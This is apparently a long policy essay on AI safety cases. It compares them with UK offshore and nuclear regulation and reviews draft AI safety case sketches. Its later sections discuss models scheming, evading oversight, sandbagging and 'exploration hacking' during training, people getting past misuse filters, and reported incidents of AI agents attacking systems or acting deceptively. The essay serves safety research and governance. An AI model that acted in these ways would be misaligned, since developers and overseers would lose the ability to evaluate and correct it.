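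California's SB 53 comes closer to planned adaptation. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish their reasons within 30 days. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. On the same schedule, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an anonymised report on serious safety incidents. The first reports are only just falling due, so California has had little chance to revise anything from experience.

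New York amended its law months before it takes effect, so legislators can't have been responding to anything companies had filed. In California, the department's recommendations cover only who has to comply, not what a developer must show, and the law won't change unless the legislature acts on them.

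## What regulators learned from the first offshore and nuclear safety cases

Nuclear companies in Britain began writing safety cases in the 1960s, and offshore oil companies followed in 1993. Officials recorded their findings as they reviewed the first offshore cases, so the oil industry is the better test of whether people learn to judge safety cases by reviewing weak ones.

### Piper Alpha and a new regulator

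On 6 July 1988, fuel leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The explosion ruptured pipework in the next section, and the disaster killed 167 people. At the time, the government regulated offshore safety mainly through detailed equipment rules and certificates for each installation. It had 41 offshore safety inspectors in July 1989, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament.

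Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his report on 12 November 1990. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. One was that companies should write a safety case for every installation, which a single regulator would have to accept. In April 1991 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated factories and nuclear sites, took over offshore safety.

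Some companies objected to formal acceptance, because factories with major hazards had been filing safety reports since the 1980s without needing anyone to accept them. Barrell, the head of HSE's offshore division, answered in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the factory reports only had to give information, whereas an offshore company had to demonstrate that its platform was safe. He argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it. He also expected HSE to draw on its considerable experience of assessing the factory reports. Its officials had therefore practised on the weaker requirement before making binding decisions, which is the order that Buhl and colleagues suggest for AI.

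The government also planned to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. The new division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year, including 108 inspectors, and aimed for about 400 by 1994. Its first recruitment campaign drew 533 applicants, according to Hansard (1991).

The government paid for a capable regulator because of the Piper Alpha disaster, and all this hiring took place before the first offshore safety cases were due. The offshore record can therefore show how a well-funded regulator improved with practice, but not that weak safety cases would create a capable regulator where none exists.

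### Two years to judge the first cases

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 came into force on 31 May 1993. Companies with existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their cases. From 30 November 1995, operating without an accepted case would be an offence.

About ten weeks before the deadline, companies had submitted safety cases for less than a quarter of the installations, according to Knott's *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (1993). But by 1 December HSE had received all 215 cases it expected, and the only late one had been delayed on its way from Norway, according to Hansard's *Offshore safety*.

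HSE then had two years to assess the safety cases. It began with 64 "exemplars", chosen so that every company would have an early case reviewed, and asked companies to apply the lessons to their other cases before HSE examined those in detail. This let HSE and the companies correct mistakes while most of the work still lay ahead.

HSE made some of those mistakes itself. In *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, an account of the first year, Jon Hudson of HSE admitted that officials had been "overassessing" and sometimes duplicating each other's work. They had also raised too many points through formal "issue notes", creating a mass of paper and some confusion. They began to settle questions by telephone or in meetings, and to send a note only if that failed. Allison (1995) later said in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* that progress had been slow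 until HSE simplified its process and guidance.

The acceptance figures fit his account. HSE had accepted 102 cases by 31 May 1995 (Hansard, 1995). By the deadline six months later, it had accepted 225 for existing installations (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). More than half of the acceptances therefore came in the last six months of the two-and-a-half-year process.

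That doesn't mean officials had become several times better at reviewing, because they had already done much of the work on many of the cases and were waiting for answers on one or two topics. The deadline also gave them a strong reason to accept a case, since refusing it would have made it illegal to keep the platform running.

HSE refused none of the cases, but Baily, who had managed safety case work in the nuclear industry before joining HSE, wrote that HSE accepted many only after companies committed to major improvements. This let it avoid both halting the industry and approving weak cases as they stood. HSE could hold companies to their promises because breaking the terms of an accepted case was an offence and inspectors could visit a platform to check that the promised equipment was there.

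The lack of refusals also hides at least one failed safety case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) lists, in a table of changes, a drilling rig whose owner had neither shown that the risks were tolerable nor committed to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

### What the first cases got wrong

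Three HSE specialists reviewed how companies had dealt with explosion risk in around 250 safety cases in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, 1995). The examples below come from that paper and from Hudson's article.

| Fault | Example | What a reviewer needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| **A method used outside its limits** | Drilling companies assumed that walls giving way at 0.2 to 0.4 bar would relieve the pressure of an explosion. The formula they used was valid only for light panels that open below 0.02 bar. | Knowledge of the method and its limits |
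| **A hazard left out** | Some companies analysed only leaks from fairly large holes, such as those over 25 millimetres, without showing that smaller leaks were harmless. Small leaks are much more common. | Knowledge of how platforms usually leak |
| **An estimate that was too low** | Some companies predicted fewer leaks than their platforms were having. | Operating records |
| **A broken argument** | Different people, including consultants, wrote different sections, so the analysis of hazards did not lead to the list of improvements. | A careful reading of the whole case |
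| **An outdated description** | A company claimed that its platform would vent an explosion safely, based on the original drawings. It had since modified the platform and installed new plant. | A comparison with the platform itself |

A careful outsider could have noticed the broken argument. Finding the other faults took engineering knowledge, operating data or a look at the platform. HSE discovered the outdated description only after it had accepted the case.

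The specialists also learned from comparing companies. Some companies assumed that an explosion of 0.3 bar would start to damage a section of a platform and that 0.6 bar would almost destroy it, while others claimed to have evidence of no significant damage below 1 bar. To see how much such differences mattered, Brighton and colleagues made a rough index of danger from each platform's area and the amount of oil and gas on it, and plotted the index against the risk each company had calculated. They concluded that differences in calculated risk might reflect the companies' methods and assumptions more than how safe the platforms were.

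HSE was able to compare companies' safety cases, as supporters of experimentalist governance recommend, without asking them to read each other's confidential cases. Its specialists then published the general lessons. An AI office could do the same.

The first cases also helped to show what evidence was missing. Several companies found a significant risk of ships hitting their platforms, but the available models were imprecise. HSE responded with a national inspection project and expected that more research would be needed. HSE and the industry also set up a database of leaks, which would let reviewers check future predictions against experience. Not all of the new research came from safety cases, since companies were already funding full-scale explosion tests and had invited modellers to predict the results before seeing them.

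The effect of HSE's questions on the platforms is less clear. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 588 formal notes about problems that would or might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of notes led to a tangible improvement, such as new equipment or a significant change in management. Another 45% led the company to explain its case more clearly, and 45% led it to supply more information. If the sample was typical, the 588 notes produced about 60 tangible improvements. Some were substantial, such as replacing six mooring lines on a floating platform, and the major changes HSE listed cost about £10,000 to £8 million each.

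HSE argued that its reviews might have had at least as much effect indirectly as directly, because companies that expected close questioning would fix problems before submitting their cases. That is plausible, and one manager said the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles", but nobody could measure this indirect effect.

HSE wanted to review the safety case for each new offshore design while the company could still change the design, but companies tended to wait until they knew the details. Some of the first 13 design cases arrived too late for HSE's comments to make much difference. In 2005 the offshore regulations replaced the design safety case with a simpler notification, which companies must send early enough to take account of HSE's comments. A frontier AI developer would also have trouble writing a detailed case before training a model, but a case submitted at launch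 would come too late to influence the training.

### Whether platforms became safer

HSE's interim evaluation drew on 13 safety cases that contained enough figures to compare risk before and after planned improvements. The companies themselves forecast that total expected deaths on those installations would fall by about 70%, from about four a year to about 1.2, once the work was finished. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the forecast reduction, and their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons.

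HSE said the regulations were unlikely to explain the whole reduction. A year later, Baily wrote that, on the evaluation's estimate, the safety case regime had cut the average worker's risk by about 70%. He was summarising his own agency's work, yet he presented a forecast from 13 cases as something the whole regime had achieved. This shows how easily false assurance can arise, even among people who know the evidence.

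Part of the problem is that so much changed at once. Aberdeen University researchers, hired by HSE to survey the industry, estimated that Cullen's recommendations had cost companies between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion by the end of 1995. They attributed a little over half of that, roughly £6 million per installation, to the safety case regulations. Companies had also begun fitting emergency shutdown valves on pipelines under 1989 rules, before anyone had to write a safety case.

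The researchers tried to separate these effects by asking managers what had changed how their companies managed safety. Nine of the 21 companies credited the regulations directly, and ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. Since Cullen had proposed safety cases, some of those companies were probably preparing for a duty they knew was coming, so the survey may understate the requirement's effect. Still, the results suggest that the accident and the inquiry mattered at least as much as the reviews.

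Managers were generally positive, though many complained about bureaucracy and doubted the calculated risk figures. Most companies had hired contractors to do the calculations, but many were moving the work in-house so that the specialists would understand the company and be available afterwards. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said that requiring every installation to have an accepted case made them more confident that companies were managing risks.

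HSE listed the workers' confidence as a benefit of safety cases. But it asked the workers before it had finished assessing the cases, and nearly a quarter of them wrongly thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company. The workers' confidence came more from the existence of a requirement than from anything in the documents. Critics fear the public would be reassured in the same way if it knew that AI developers had to file safety cases.

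### What inspectors found a decade later

Baily warned in 1996 that companies might treat HSE's acceptance of a safety case as the end of the project. Onshore teams had usually managed the writing, with a lot of help from consultants who left once the case was accepted. Offshore workers found the documents hard to relate to their jobs, so practices could easily drift from what the company had promised. Brighton and colleagues had also noticed that companies' calculations depended on assumptions about how well safety equipment would work, and that these assumptions were sometimes buried in reference documents. This made the specialists doubt that anyone was maintaining the equipment to that standard.

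Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected the equipment on offshore installations under Key Programme 3. Teams of three inspectors, usually including two specialists from different disciplines, scored each topic red, amber or green, according to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*. Offshore Technology reported that the teams covered about 40% of the roughly 250 platforms in British waters and found the physical state of the plant below the desired standard on nearly 60% of those they visited.

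Some companies had large maintenance backlogs, and Offshore magazine's *Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (2007) reported that many senior managers made too little use of data on the condition of their equipment. Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* reported that the industry also poorly understood how barriers, such as the systems that detect or contain a leak, help to prevent a major accident. A major purpose of an offshore safety case is to explain how such barriers control risk.

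By law, each of those platforms needed an accepted safety case to operate. The inspectors scored maintenance, so their results don't show how many cases were wrong when HSE accepted them. Equipment deteriorates with age, and many platforms were decades old. But an argument that a platform is safe because its fire pumps will start gives little assurance if nobody maintains the pumps, and officials who only read the case would not discover that.

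Conditions improved after HSE published the results and threatened companies with closure or prosecution. *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (Safety and Health Practitioner, 2009) reports that a follow-up review in 2009 found good progress, although more work was needed to sustain it. A minister had commissioned the review during a parliamentary debate marking 20 years since Piper Alpha. The improvement came from inspection, publicity and political pressure, and reviewing new documents seems to have contributed little.

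The regulations changed for similarly mixed reasons. The 1992 regulations required companies to submit a revised case every three years, so HSE had expected about 60 resubmissions a year from 1997. New regulations, in force from April 2006, replaced this with a thorough review by the company at least every five years. Officials and companies seem to have learned from using the system, since both had complained of too much paper. The 2015 regulations instead put into British law a European directive written after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They covered damage to the environment, which the 1992 cases had not had to address.

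HSE also had to keep recruiting. It later merged its offshore division into a wider energy division, which trade unions said went against two of Cullen's recommendations. Energy Voice reported that HSE was then looking for 19 new offshore inspectors, with starting salaries above £87,000 for some specialists. When experienced reviewers leave, the regulator loses what they learned from reviewing cases, so a government has to keep paying to replace that experience.

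### Nuclear power and the risk of a heavy regime

Britain's nuclear regime also began after an accident. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire and released radioactive material. Parliament passed a licensing law in 1959 and created an inspectorate to enforce it. In 1979 the inspectorate first published its Safety Assessment Principles, which set out how inspectors judge a safety case. Inspectors had by then been judging safety cases for well over a decade, which supports the argument that officials needn't agree on methods before they start.

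The regulator revised the principles in 1992, 2006 and 2014. Each time it could draw on years of reviews, but outside events also prompted changes. The 1992 version followed a long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, and the 2014 version took account of the 2011 Fukushima accident. As with offshore regulation, it is hard to say how much officials learned just from reading safety cases.

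Experience has not made nuclear regulators' reviews quick. Since 2007 the regulators have assessed new reactor designs before a company commits to building them at a particular site. Their review of the French EPR, the first design to pass, took about five years and ended in 2012. Reviews of a Japanese boiling water reactor and a Chinese design, which ended in 2017 and 2022, also took about five years each. These were different reactors from different companies, so the regulators may have become more skilled while the work stayed as hard. But AI developers release new models every few months, and this record gives no reason to expect that practice will make reviews fast enough for them.

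In 2025 a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist who used to run Britain's competition regulator, reviewed nuclear regulation. It concluded that the system had become too complex, too averse to risk and too concerned with process, which added cost and delay without matching gains in safety. The review also covered planning and environmental rules, so only part of its criticism concerns safety cases. Still, it suggests that a mature regime can also fail by demanding too much.

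A safety case regime can be lax, as critics usually worry, and burdensome at the same time. Offshore managers complained of too much paper, and a decade later inspectors found neglected equipment. An official can spend months on a long document and still miss what matters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites Fingleton when it warns that safety cases risk becoming detached from the understanding needed to make good decisions. It also warns that companies may use AI to write documents that read well but that nobody at the company understands, a danger the first offshore reviewers did not face. In 1994 Hudson's colleagues could tell from a badly connected argument that different people had written the parts separately, a clue that reviewers of AI safety cases may no longer get.

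They propose that the decision-maker should also have to show that she understands the case, for example by explaining it, using it to make predictions and saying what she does not grasp. They tried the method on two scenarios, but not on any real decision-makers.

### What frontier AI lacks

HSE's specialists could find faults in the first cases because engineers already knew a good deal about explosions. They could point out that a formula was valid only below a certain pressure, and full-scale tests would soon show which models were best. A reviewer of an inability argument has some comparable knowledge, because she can judge whether a trial was large enough. No such knowledge exists for judging a claim that a capable model is not hiding its aims. A reviewer could read many arguments for such claims and learn to spot inconsistencies without finding out which claims were true.

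Oil companies could also check their predictions against records. A platform typically had a few leaks a year, so a company that predicted far fewer could soon see its mistake. Larch's reviewer would have almost no record of biological attacks to check the safety case against.

Other AI risks may be more like leaks. Companies can count how often their agents try to get around restrictions or their monitoring misses a planted attack, and some incidents are already public. If developers reported these events in a common format, reviewers could use the reports to check claims about monitoring, as HSE hoped to do with its database of leaks. An office that wanted its reviewers to learn quickly might start with safety cases about such risks.

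Inspection would work for only some parts of an AI safety case. An inspector could check who has access to a model's weights, whether filters are running and whether staff respond to alerts, much as she would inspect an offshore platform. The discovery that Anthropic's filters had not run on many contractors' conversations shows that such checks would find problems. But she can't look inside a model and see whether it lacks a dangerous ability, as she could see new equipment blocking a vent on a platform. Models also change much faster than platforms, so she would have to return more often.

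The number of cases also differs. HSE accepted 225 in its first two and a half years. If AI companies submitted a dozen a year, as in the earlier example, an office would need nearly 19 years to see as many. It could ask for cases on smaller models or internal uses, but those would add to companies' work, and the office might learn different lessons from them.

The existing AI offices would also start with fewer resources than HSE had. HSE had assessed factory reports for years, could hire people from the nuclear industry, and was due to have £35 million for offshore safety in 1994/95. That was more than $50 million at the time, or about five times the current budget of the American testing centre, CAISI, before adjusting for inflation. Britain's AISI is better placed than CAISI, but it has no power to require safety cases.

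## What drafting AI safety cases has shown to be missing

Offshore reviewers could tell companies which evidence was missing because engineers already understood explosions. AI researchers have had to find out by drafting safety cases, including several for systems nobody has built. Joshua Clymer and his co-authors hoped in their 2024 paper that setting out safety arguments would prompt the research needed to support them. People who want safety cases now similarly argue that a draft can fail as an argument and still show what evidence is missing.

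The published drafts partly support this. They identify specific gaps, and the UK's AISI based part of its research agenda on one of the drafts. But researchers already knew about most of the gaps, and writing a draft does little to expose a danger its writers didn't think to include.

### How to sketch a safety case

A safety case sketch lays out the argument a developer would make and marks the evidence that does not yet exist. Several AI sketches use Claims, Arguments, Evidence diagrams, which safety engineers already used in other fields. The writer starts with a top claim and breaks it down until a test, a study or a proof could settle each part.

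Suppose Larch's developer wants to add a part on cyberattacks. That part might start with the claim that offering Larch creates no unacceptable risk of such attacks. No test could settle that, so the writer splits it into separate claims about different attackers and targets. She can also swap a claim for one that is easier to check. "Larch can't help an untrained person break into a water company's network" might become "Larch scores no better than a beginner on 40 hacking puzzles". She then has to support the split with a claim that the list of attackers is complete, and the swap with a claim that puzzle scores predict success in real attacks.

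The writer then looks for evidence for the lowest claims and leaves a blank where she finds none. Perhaps the company has Larch's puzzle scores but has never given the puzzles to beginners. It could fill that blank in a few weeks by hiring some. It may also have no evidence that people who solve more puzzles are better at attacking real networks. Filling that blank would take difficult research, because nobody can let volunteers attack a water company. The company's testers can work on the first kind of blank and outside researchers on the second.

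Finally, she writes down the defeaters, such as the possibility that staff wanted to release Larch and so chose puzzles it was bad at. These steps don't make the argument good. Buhl and colleagues said they were not claiming that a case like the one sketched in their 2024 paper would be sound, even for near-term systems.

### The cyber template

Larch's puzzles come from a real proposal, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). It gives developers an outline for arguing that a model can't add much to the risk of cyberattacks. Each threat consists of an attacker, a method and a target, and developers test the easiest threats first. If a model can't raise someone without technical training to the level of a beginner in cybersecurity, the researchers think it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder attacks.

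Working through the template, they found that developers lacked good data on how much a model helps people, because volunteers in a trial may not have a real attacker's motivation or constraints. They thought this made any inability argument less credible. They also had no systematic way to deal with defeaters or decide which mattered most. Their template covered AI that makes an attacker more skilled, but not AI that lets attackers strike more often or AI that attacks on its own. They treated every claim in it as true or false, with no measure of confidence.

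The deepest gap was that the drafters couldn't say when a list of threats or tests was complete, a problem they called "perhaps the core challenge". They assumed without evidence that they had considered every relevant feature of the puzzles, and every reason why a test might understate what a model can do. A reviewer with only a day for a case like this should probably spend it on those two assumptions.

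The researchers also declined to put a number on acceptable risk, because nobody could reliably evaluate a model against one. They thought linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than the methods could provide. Larch's limit of one in a million a year is open to this objection.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes an inability argument about scheming, the pursuit of hidden aims, for real models including Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

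They support it by claiming that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in this way, and that the model lacks at least one of them. The abilities are evading oversight about as well as the top 5% of people and having a basic understanding of its own situation. The researchers treated the argument as valid unless a model passed both at least four of their five tests of evasion and at least nine of their eleven tests of self-awareness. The best models passed two of the evasion tests and three of the self-awareness tests.

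The argument still holds if a model does well on one group of tests, but it has no backup for its first claim, which rests on a comparison with human employees. Normal workplace oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so the researchers infer that a model would need similar skill. They acknowledge that AI systems may differ from employees in ways that make this estimate wrong. If so, more reassuring results on the same tests would not fix the argument.

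The researchers also had groups of only five people to compare some of the models' results with. That is too few to estimate what the top 5% can do, so they used the better half of each group instead. They called the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary", and they had no check for a model that deliberately did badly. In future they want to use more kinds of evidence and rely less on each. Outside reviewers have since begun to examine the case.

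### A draft for models that can do harm

Once a model is too capable for Google DeepMind to argue that it is unable to cause serious harm, the company plans to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse (Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*).

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) drafts a safety case for an invented company. The company pays skilled people to get past its filters and records how long each dangerous answer takes them. It then asks whether the extra time would deter a real attacker. An attacker who needs 200 answers and could get ten a day without filters would finish in 20 days. If evading the filters adds 30 days, he would finish on day 50. The filters have worked if most people like him give up before then.

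The draft turns this into a calculation of the harm a model adds each year:

added harm = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds is *p₁(t)* with the safeguarded model and *p₀(t)* without any AI assistant. The function *f(t)* describes how long people keep trying. Safeguards lower *p₁* by making each step slower.

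Larch's limit is a probability, so *D* drops out of the formula. If 20 people a year tried to cause a release, Larch could add no more than about one in 20 million to the average person's chance of success. No trial could measure a change that small. The company's threshold of 10 percentage points for laboratory work would be strict enough only if all but about one in 2 million attempts failed at the other steps. If 200 people tried, it would have to be all but about one in 20 million. Nobody can count people who try in secret, so the company can't establish even the first number in the formula.

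Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model. Their written-out case uses expert judgement as evidence at seven points, including whether the test requests resemble real ones and whether the calculation errs on the side of caution. They also warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies by "crying wolf".

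The researchers' invented company gives itself a month to fix a failure. In a simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit after someone found a way around all the safeguards, so a fix within a month would come in time. But that result depends on example values they chose. The argument would fail for an attack that takes a few days or a few requests, a problem they left to future work.

Goemans and colleagues therefore had a point about false precision, but Larch's numbers exposed a gap that a claim without numbers would have hidden. A developer can use rough figures to find out what it doesn't know without using them to justify a release.

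### The sketch based on debate

It is hardest to argue that a model could do great harm but would not choose to. AISI staff attempted this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025). The paper describes an AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that a company uses for its own research. The danger is that the agent sabotages the work by producing false results. It works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre.

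The company has trained the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, human judges (or a simulation of them) decide who is right, and training rewards the winner. The safety argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates that well gives correct answers nearly all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps training it.
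4. The few remaining errors could not add up to a disaster.

The team couldn't support the first claim because nobody knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids its best arguments during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. The team called this a major gap. They also assumed that exploration hacking was the main way for training to go wrong, but they described that assumption as "mostly a hunch" and left its evidence box blank.

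They left another gap under the second claim. Their argument worked only if small errors in the debaters' probability estimates didn't change the final answer, and they weren't sure how to show this. They also expected it to be very hard to show that human judges don't make the same mistakes repeatedly. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias the judges shared. The experimental evidence was limited too. Debate had helped judges when the debaters knew things the judges didn't, but not when the debaters knew little or nothing more than the judges.

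The third and fourth claims fail if a single error could be catastrophic, which the team thought would probably be true of the most dangerous systems. The team concluded that the argument was not strong with current techniques.

Still, this sketch is probably the best evidence that a failed argument can be useful. Drafting it showed that the argument didn't have to define or detect scheming, which is a notoriously vague concept. If judges reward the right answers, the developer only needs to show that the model did not pass up a lot of reward during training. That problem is still unsolved, but it is much clearer. Drafting the sketch also made it possible to rank some gaps. The gap about small errors matters less for safety than it first appears, because the proposed form of debate returns no answer when such errors could change the result, which makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous.

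### What safety engineers think the sketches leave out

A sketch can expose gaps only in the argument its writer chose to make. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have gone wrong by starting with that argument. In established practice, engineers start with a hazard analysis. They list what could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe it would be, then remove each hazard or, if they can't, reduce it. They log the remaining risks, and a named person decides whether to accept them. Engineers build the safety case from this work.

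Most of the draft AI safety cases start from a danger the writers had already picked. Goemans and colleagues mention two standard methods of hazard analysis, one of which involves working out how each part of a system could fail, but only in a section they marked as outside their template. If Larch's developer worked the same way, it might discover that it had no estimate of how many untrained people try to make weapons, and still never think of the trained microbiologist. It would be more likely to think of her if it did a hazard analysis, because it would consider who could do harm with Larch before deciding what to test.

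Feakins and colleagues also object to how the cyber template handles new kinds of attack. It goes straight from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk of them to the evidence, which consists of plans to monitor for attacks, update the safety case and shut the model down in an emergency. They say a proper case needs an argument connecting the two. Writing one would expose a gap, because a company that can spot a new kind of attack hasn't shown that its model won't make one possible. Goemans and colleagues partly recognised this when they listed the possibility of harm coming too fast for anyone to respond.

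The complaint that AI researchers concentrate on the moment of release fits the cyber template and Google DeepMind's case fairly well. It fits the debate sketch and the safeguards draft less well, because the sketch's central evidence concerns training and the draft has the company keep testing its filters after release. Feakins and colleagues include the latter two in their survey of the field.

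Their own case study starts from two hazardous events, one in which a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also work through the weapons example separately. The model learned about weapons from training data too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains it on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and adds a further technique because some harmful answers still get through. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to accept the side effect that training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users. None of the other drafts has a comparable step in which a named person accepts a specific leftover risk.

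But the case study is less useful for finding out what evidence is missing. The researchers call it basic, and they cite published work on safety techniques as evidence instead of results from a particular model. A paper showing that a technique reduced harmful answers in one system does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable in another. The researchers also set no level at which the developer should stop. They concede that many of the numerical methods engineers use elsewhere may not work for AI. Borrowing established practice would therefore improve the search for hazards without settling how to measure them.

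### Whether anyone acted on the gaps

Drafting safety cases has had its clearest influence at AISI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues report that writing the debate sketch clarified their thinking, suggested new research directions and formed the basis of the alignment section of the institute's research agenda, published the same month.

This is the team's own account, and the sketch and the agenda came from the same institute. Geoffrey Irving, a member of the team, had helped propose debate as a training method in 2018, and the team was already working on a new form of debate when it wrote the sketch. AISI would almost certainly have studied debate anyway. The sketch more plausibly affected which questions about debate AISI put first.

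The other gaps have a similar history.

| Gap | What researchers knew beforehand | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **How well people do on the tests given to models** | Trials with people were expensive and unrealistic | Phuong and colleagues still had groups as small as five |
| **Whether a model is hiding its abilities** | Some had warned of it, but Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it | Google DeepMind's case had no check for it |
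| **AI systems that attack on their own** | A recognised but speculative risk | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| **How confident to be in each claim** | Safety engineers had studied this for years | Clymer and colleagues put numbers on risk, though not on confidence in each claim |
| **False arguments that are too hard to refute in a debate** | Researchers had described the problem in 2020 | AISI's team already had a possible fix in progress |
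| **Whether a model held back during training** | Ryan Greenblatt had published possible countermeasures two months before the sketch | AISI's agenda covers further work on the sketch's open problems |

Researchers already knew about all six problems in some form, so drafting mainly helped them see where each would break a safety argument, which is still useful. Goemans and colleagues identified the lack of data on human performance in 2024, and Google DeepMind's researchers ran into the same gap when working on a different risk. Clymer and colleagues relied on expert estimates for much of what they might have learned from such data. When the same missing evidence holds up separate teams, a funder has a good reason to pay for it. The drafts can't show whether any funder has done so, because they came out before anyone could respond.

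Early drafts clearly influenced later ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues followed the notation of the cyber template, and Phuong and colleagues cite it as a model for the structure of their case. But later writers did not always fill the gaps in earlier drafts. For example, the check for hidden abilities was still missing.

Phuong and colleagues also produced new tests and put the code in a public library for other developers to use. Three of the tests revise ones that Google DeepMind researchers had published in 2024, and three more draw heavily on another paper. The company would probably have built similar tests without a safety case. The case added a reason to measure two abilities together and a score at which the company would have to stop relying on the argument.

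No law required any of these four drafts, which supports the view that capacity can grow without a mandate. But only Google DeepMind's covered existing models, and the writers of the other three could leave parts of their cases unfinished without delaying a product. A legal duty would make companies look for gaps in the evidence about their own models.

### Inability arguments in late 2026

The inability argument now applies less widely to frontier models than it did when researchers began drafting safety cases. Biology was among the first areas where it weakened. According to Clymer and colleagues, by May 2025 OpenAI had reported that some of its tests placed its models very close to its high-risk threshold, and Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for a new model. OpenAI has since begun treating some models as past a threshold, so the argument can't be used for them.

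In cybersecurity, the template's easiest test would now be a serious obstacle to a safety case for the strongest models. AISI's results for the Mythos preview would make it hard to argue that such a model, without safeguards, can't help an untrained person do as well as a beginner.

Google DeepMind's scheming argument no longer covers these models, by its own terms. Phuong and colleagues said it held for the models they tested and their immediate successors, and they expected models to become more aware of their situation soon. A developer would have to run the tests again. If a model scored high, the developer would need harder tests or a different argument, though the scores would not prove the model dangerous, because the researchers deliberately made the tests fairly easy.

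Mythos 5's attack on a real GitHub project also shows how narrow the case is, because the model was deceptive while badly mistaken about its situation. A model that lacks the awareness needed for scheming could still do harm by misunderstanding where it is.

The argument still works in some cases. METR accepted a version of it for Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research, though only with the help of later evidence. Less capable models can still pass the kind of test that Goemans and colleagues described.

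The arguments that could replace the inability argument as a developer's main defence also depend on it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that their agent is not clever enough to manipulate its own training, and suggest testing whether the AI that imitates human judges can deceive them. They say it is an open question whether this would work for a sufficiently capable judge. Clymer and colleagues assume that their assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own, and rely on evidence from 2024 that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A company using their case for a model released in late 2026 would need new evidence for both claims before it could make any argument about its filters.

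## Whether writing safety cases builds assurance teams inside developers

Supporters of legally required safety cases expect the requirement to make companies hire people to write them, appoint others to check them, and change their plans when the argument for safety fails. Nobody can test this directly until a law requires safety cases. The nearest evidence is how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have handled their own promises to assess and document risk, and the lighter reporting duties in California and the EU.

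### Learning or keeping up appearances

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave a less hopeful account of how companies respond to a vague duty. From the early 1990s she studied employers' responses to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Many opened equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies and complaint procedures, which signalled that they took the law seriously whether or not they changed whom they hired or promoted. In her 2016 book *Working Law*, Edelman argued that judges had come to treat these offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required. She thought the offices were sometimes more than show, because their staff sometimes won real changes.

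A duty to write safety cases would be vague in the same way, since nobody has settled what a good one contains. Suppose a law made Larch's developer write one. It could set up a team that finds the biology trial too small and delays the launch by two months to run a bigger one. Or it could set up a team that describes the small trial in better prose. Either way, it would have a new office and a thick document, so an outsider would have to look for other signs that people were learning:

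- A safety case, or the review of one, delayed a launch, stopped a training run or changed a product.
- A reviewer who does not answer to the people building or selling the model can refuse to approve it.
- The company acts on what reviewers find before an accident forces it to.
- Staff finish the case before the decision it is meant to inform.
- People who object keep their jobs, and experienced writers and reviewers stay.

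No single sign is conclusive. For example, a safety case that stopped nothing might still be a good one, because a model with no serious faults would pass an honest review.

### What graders can see from outside

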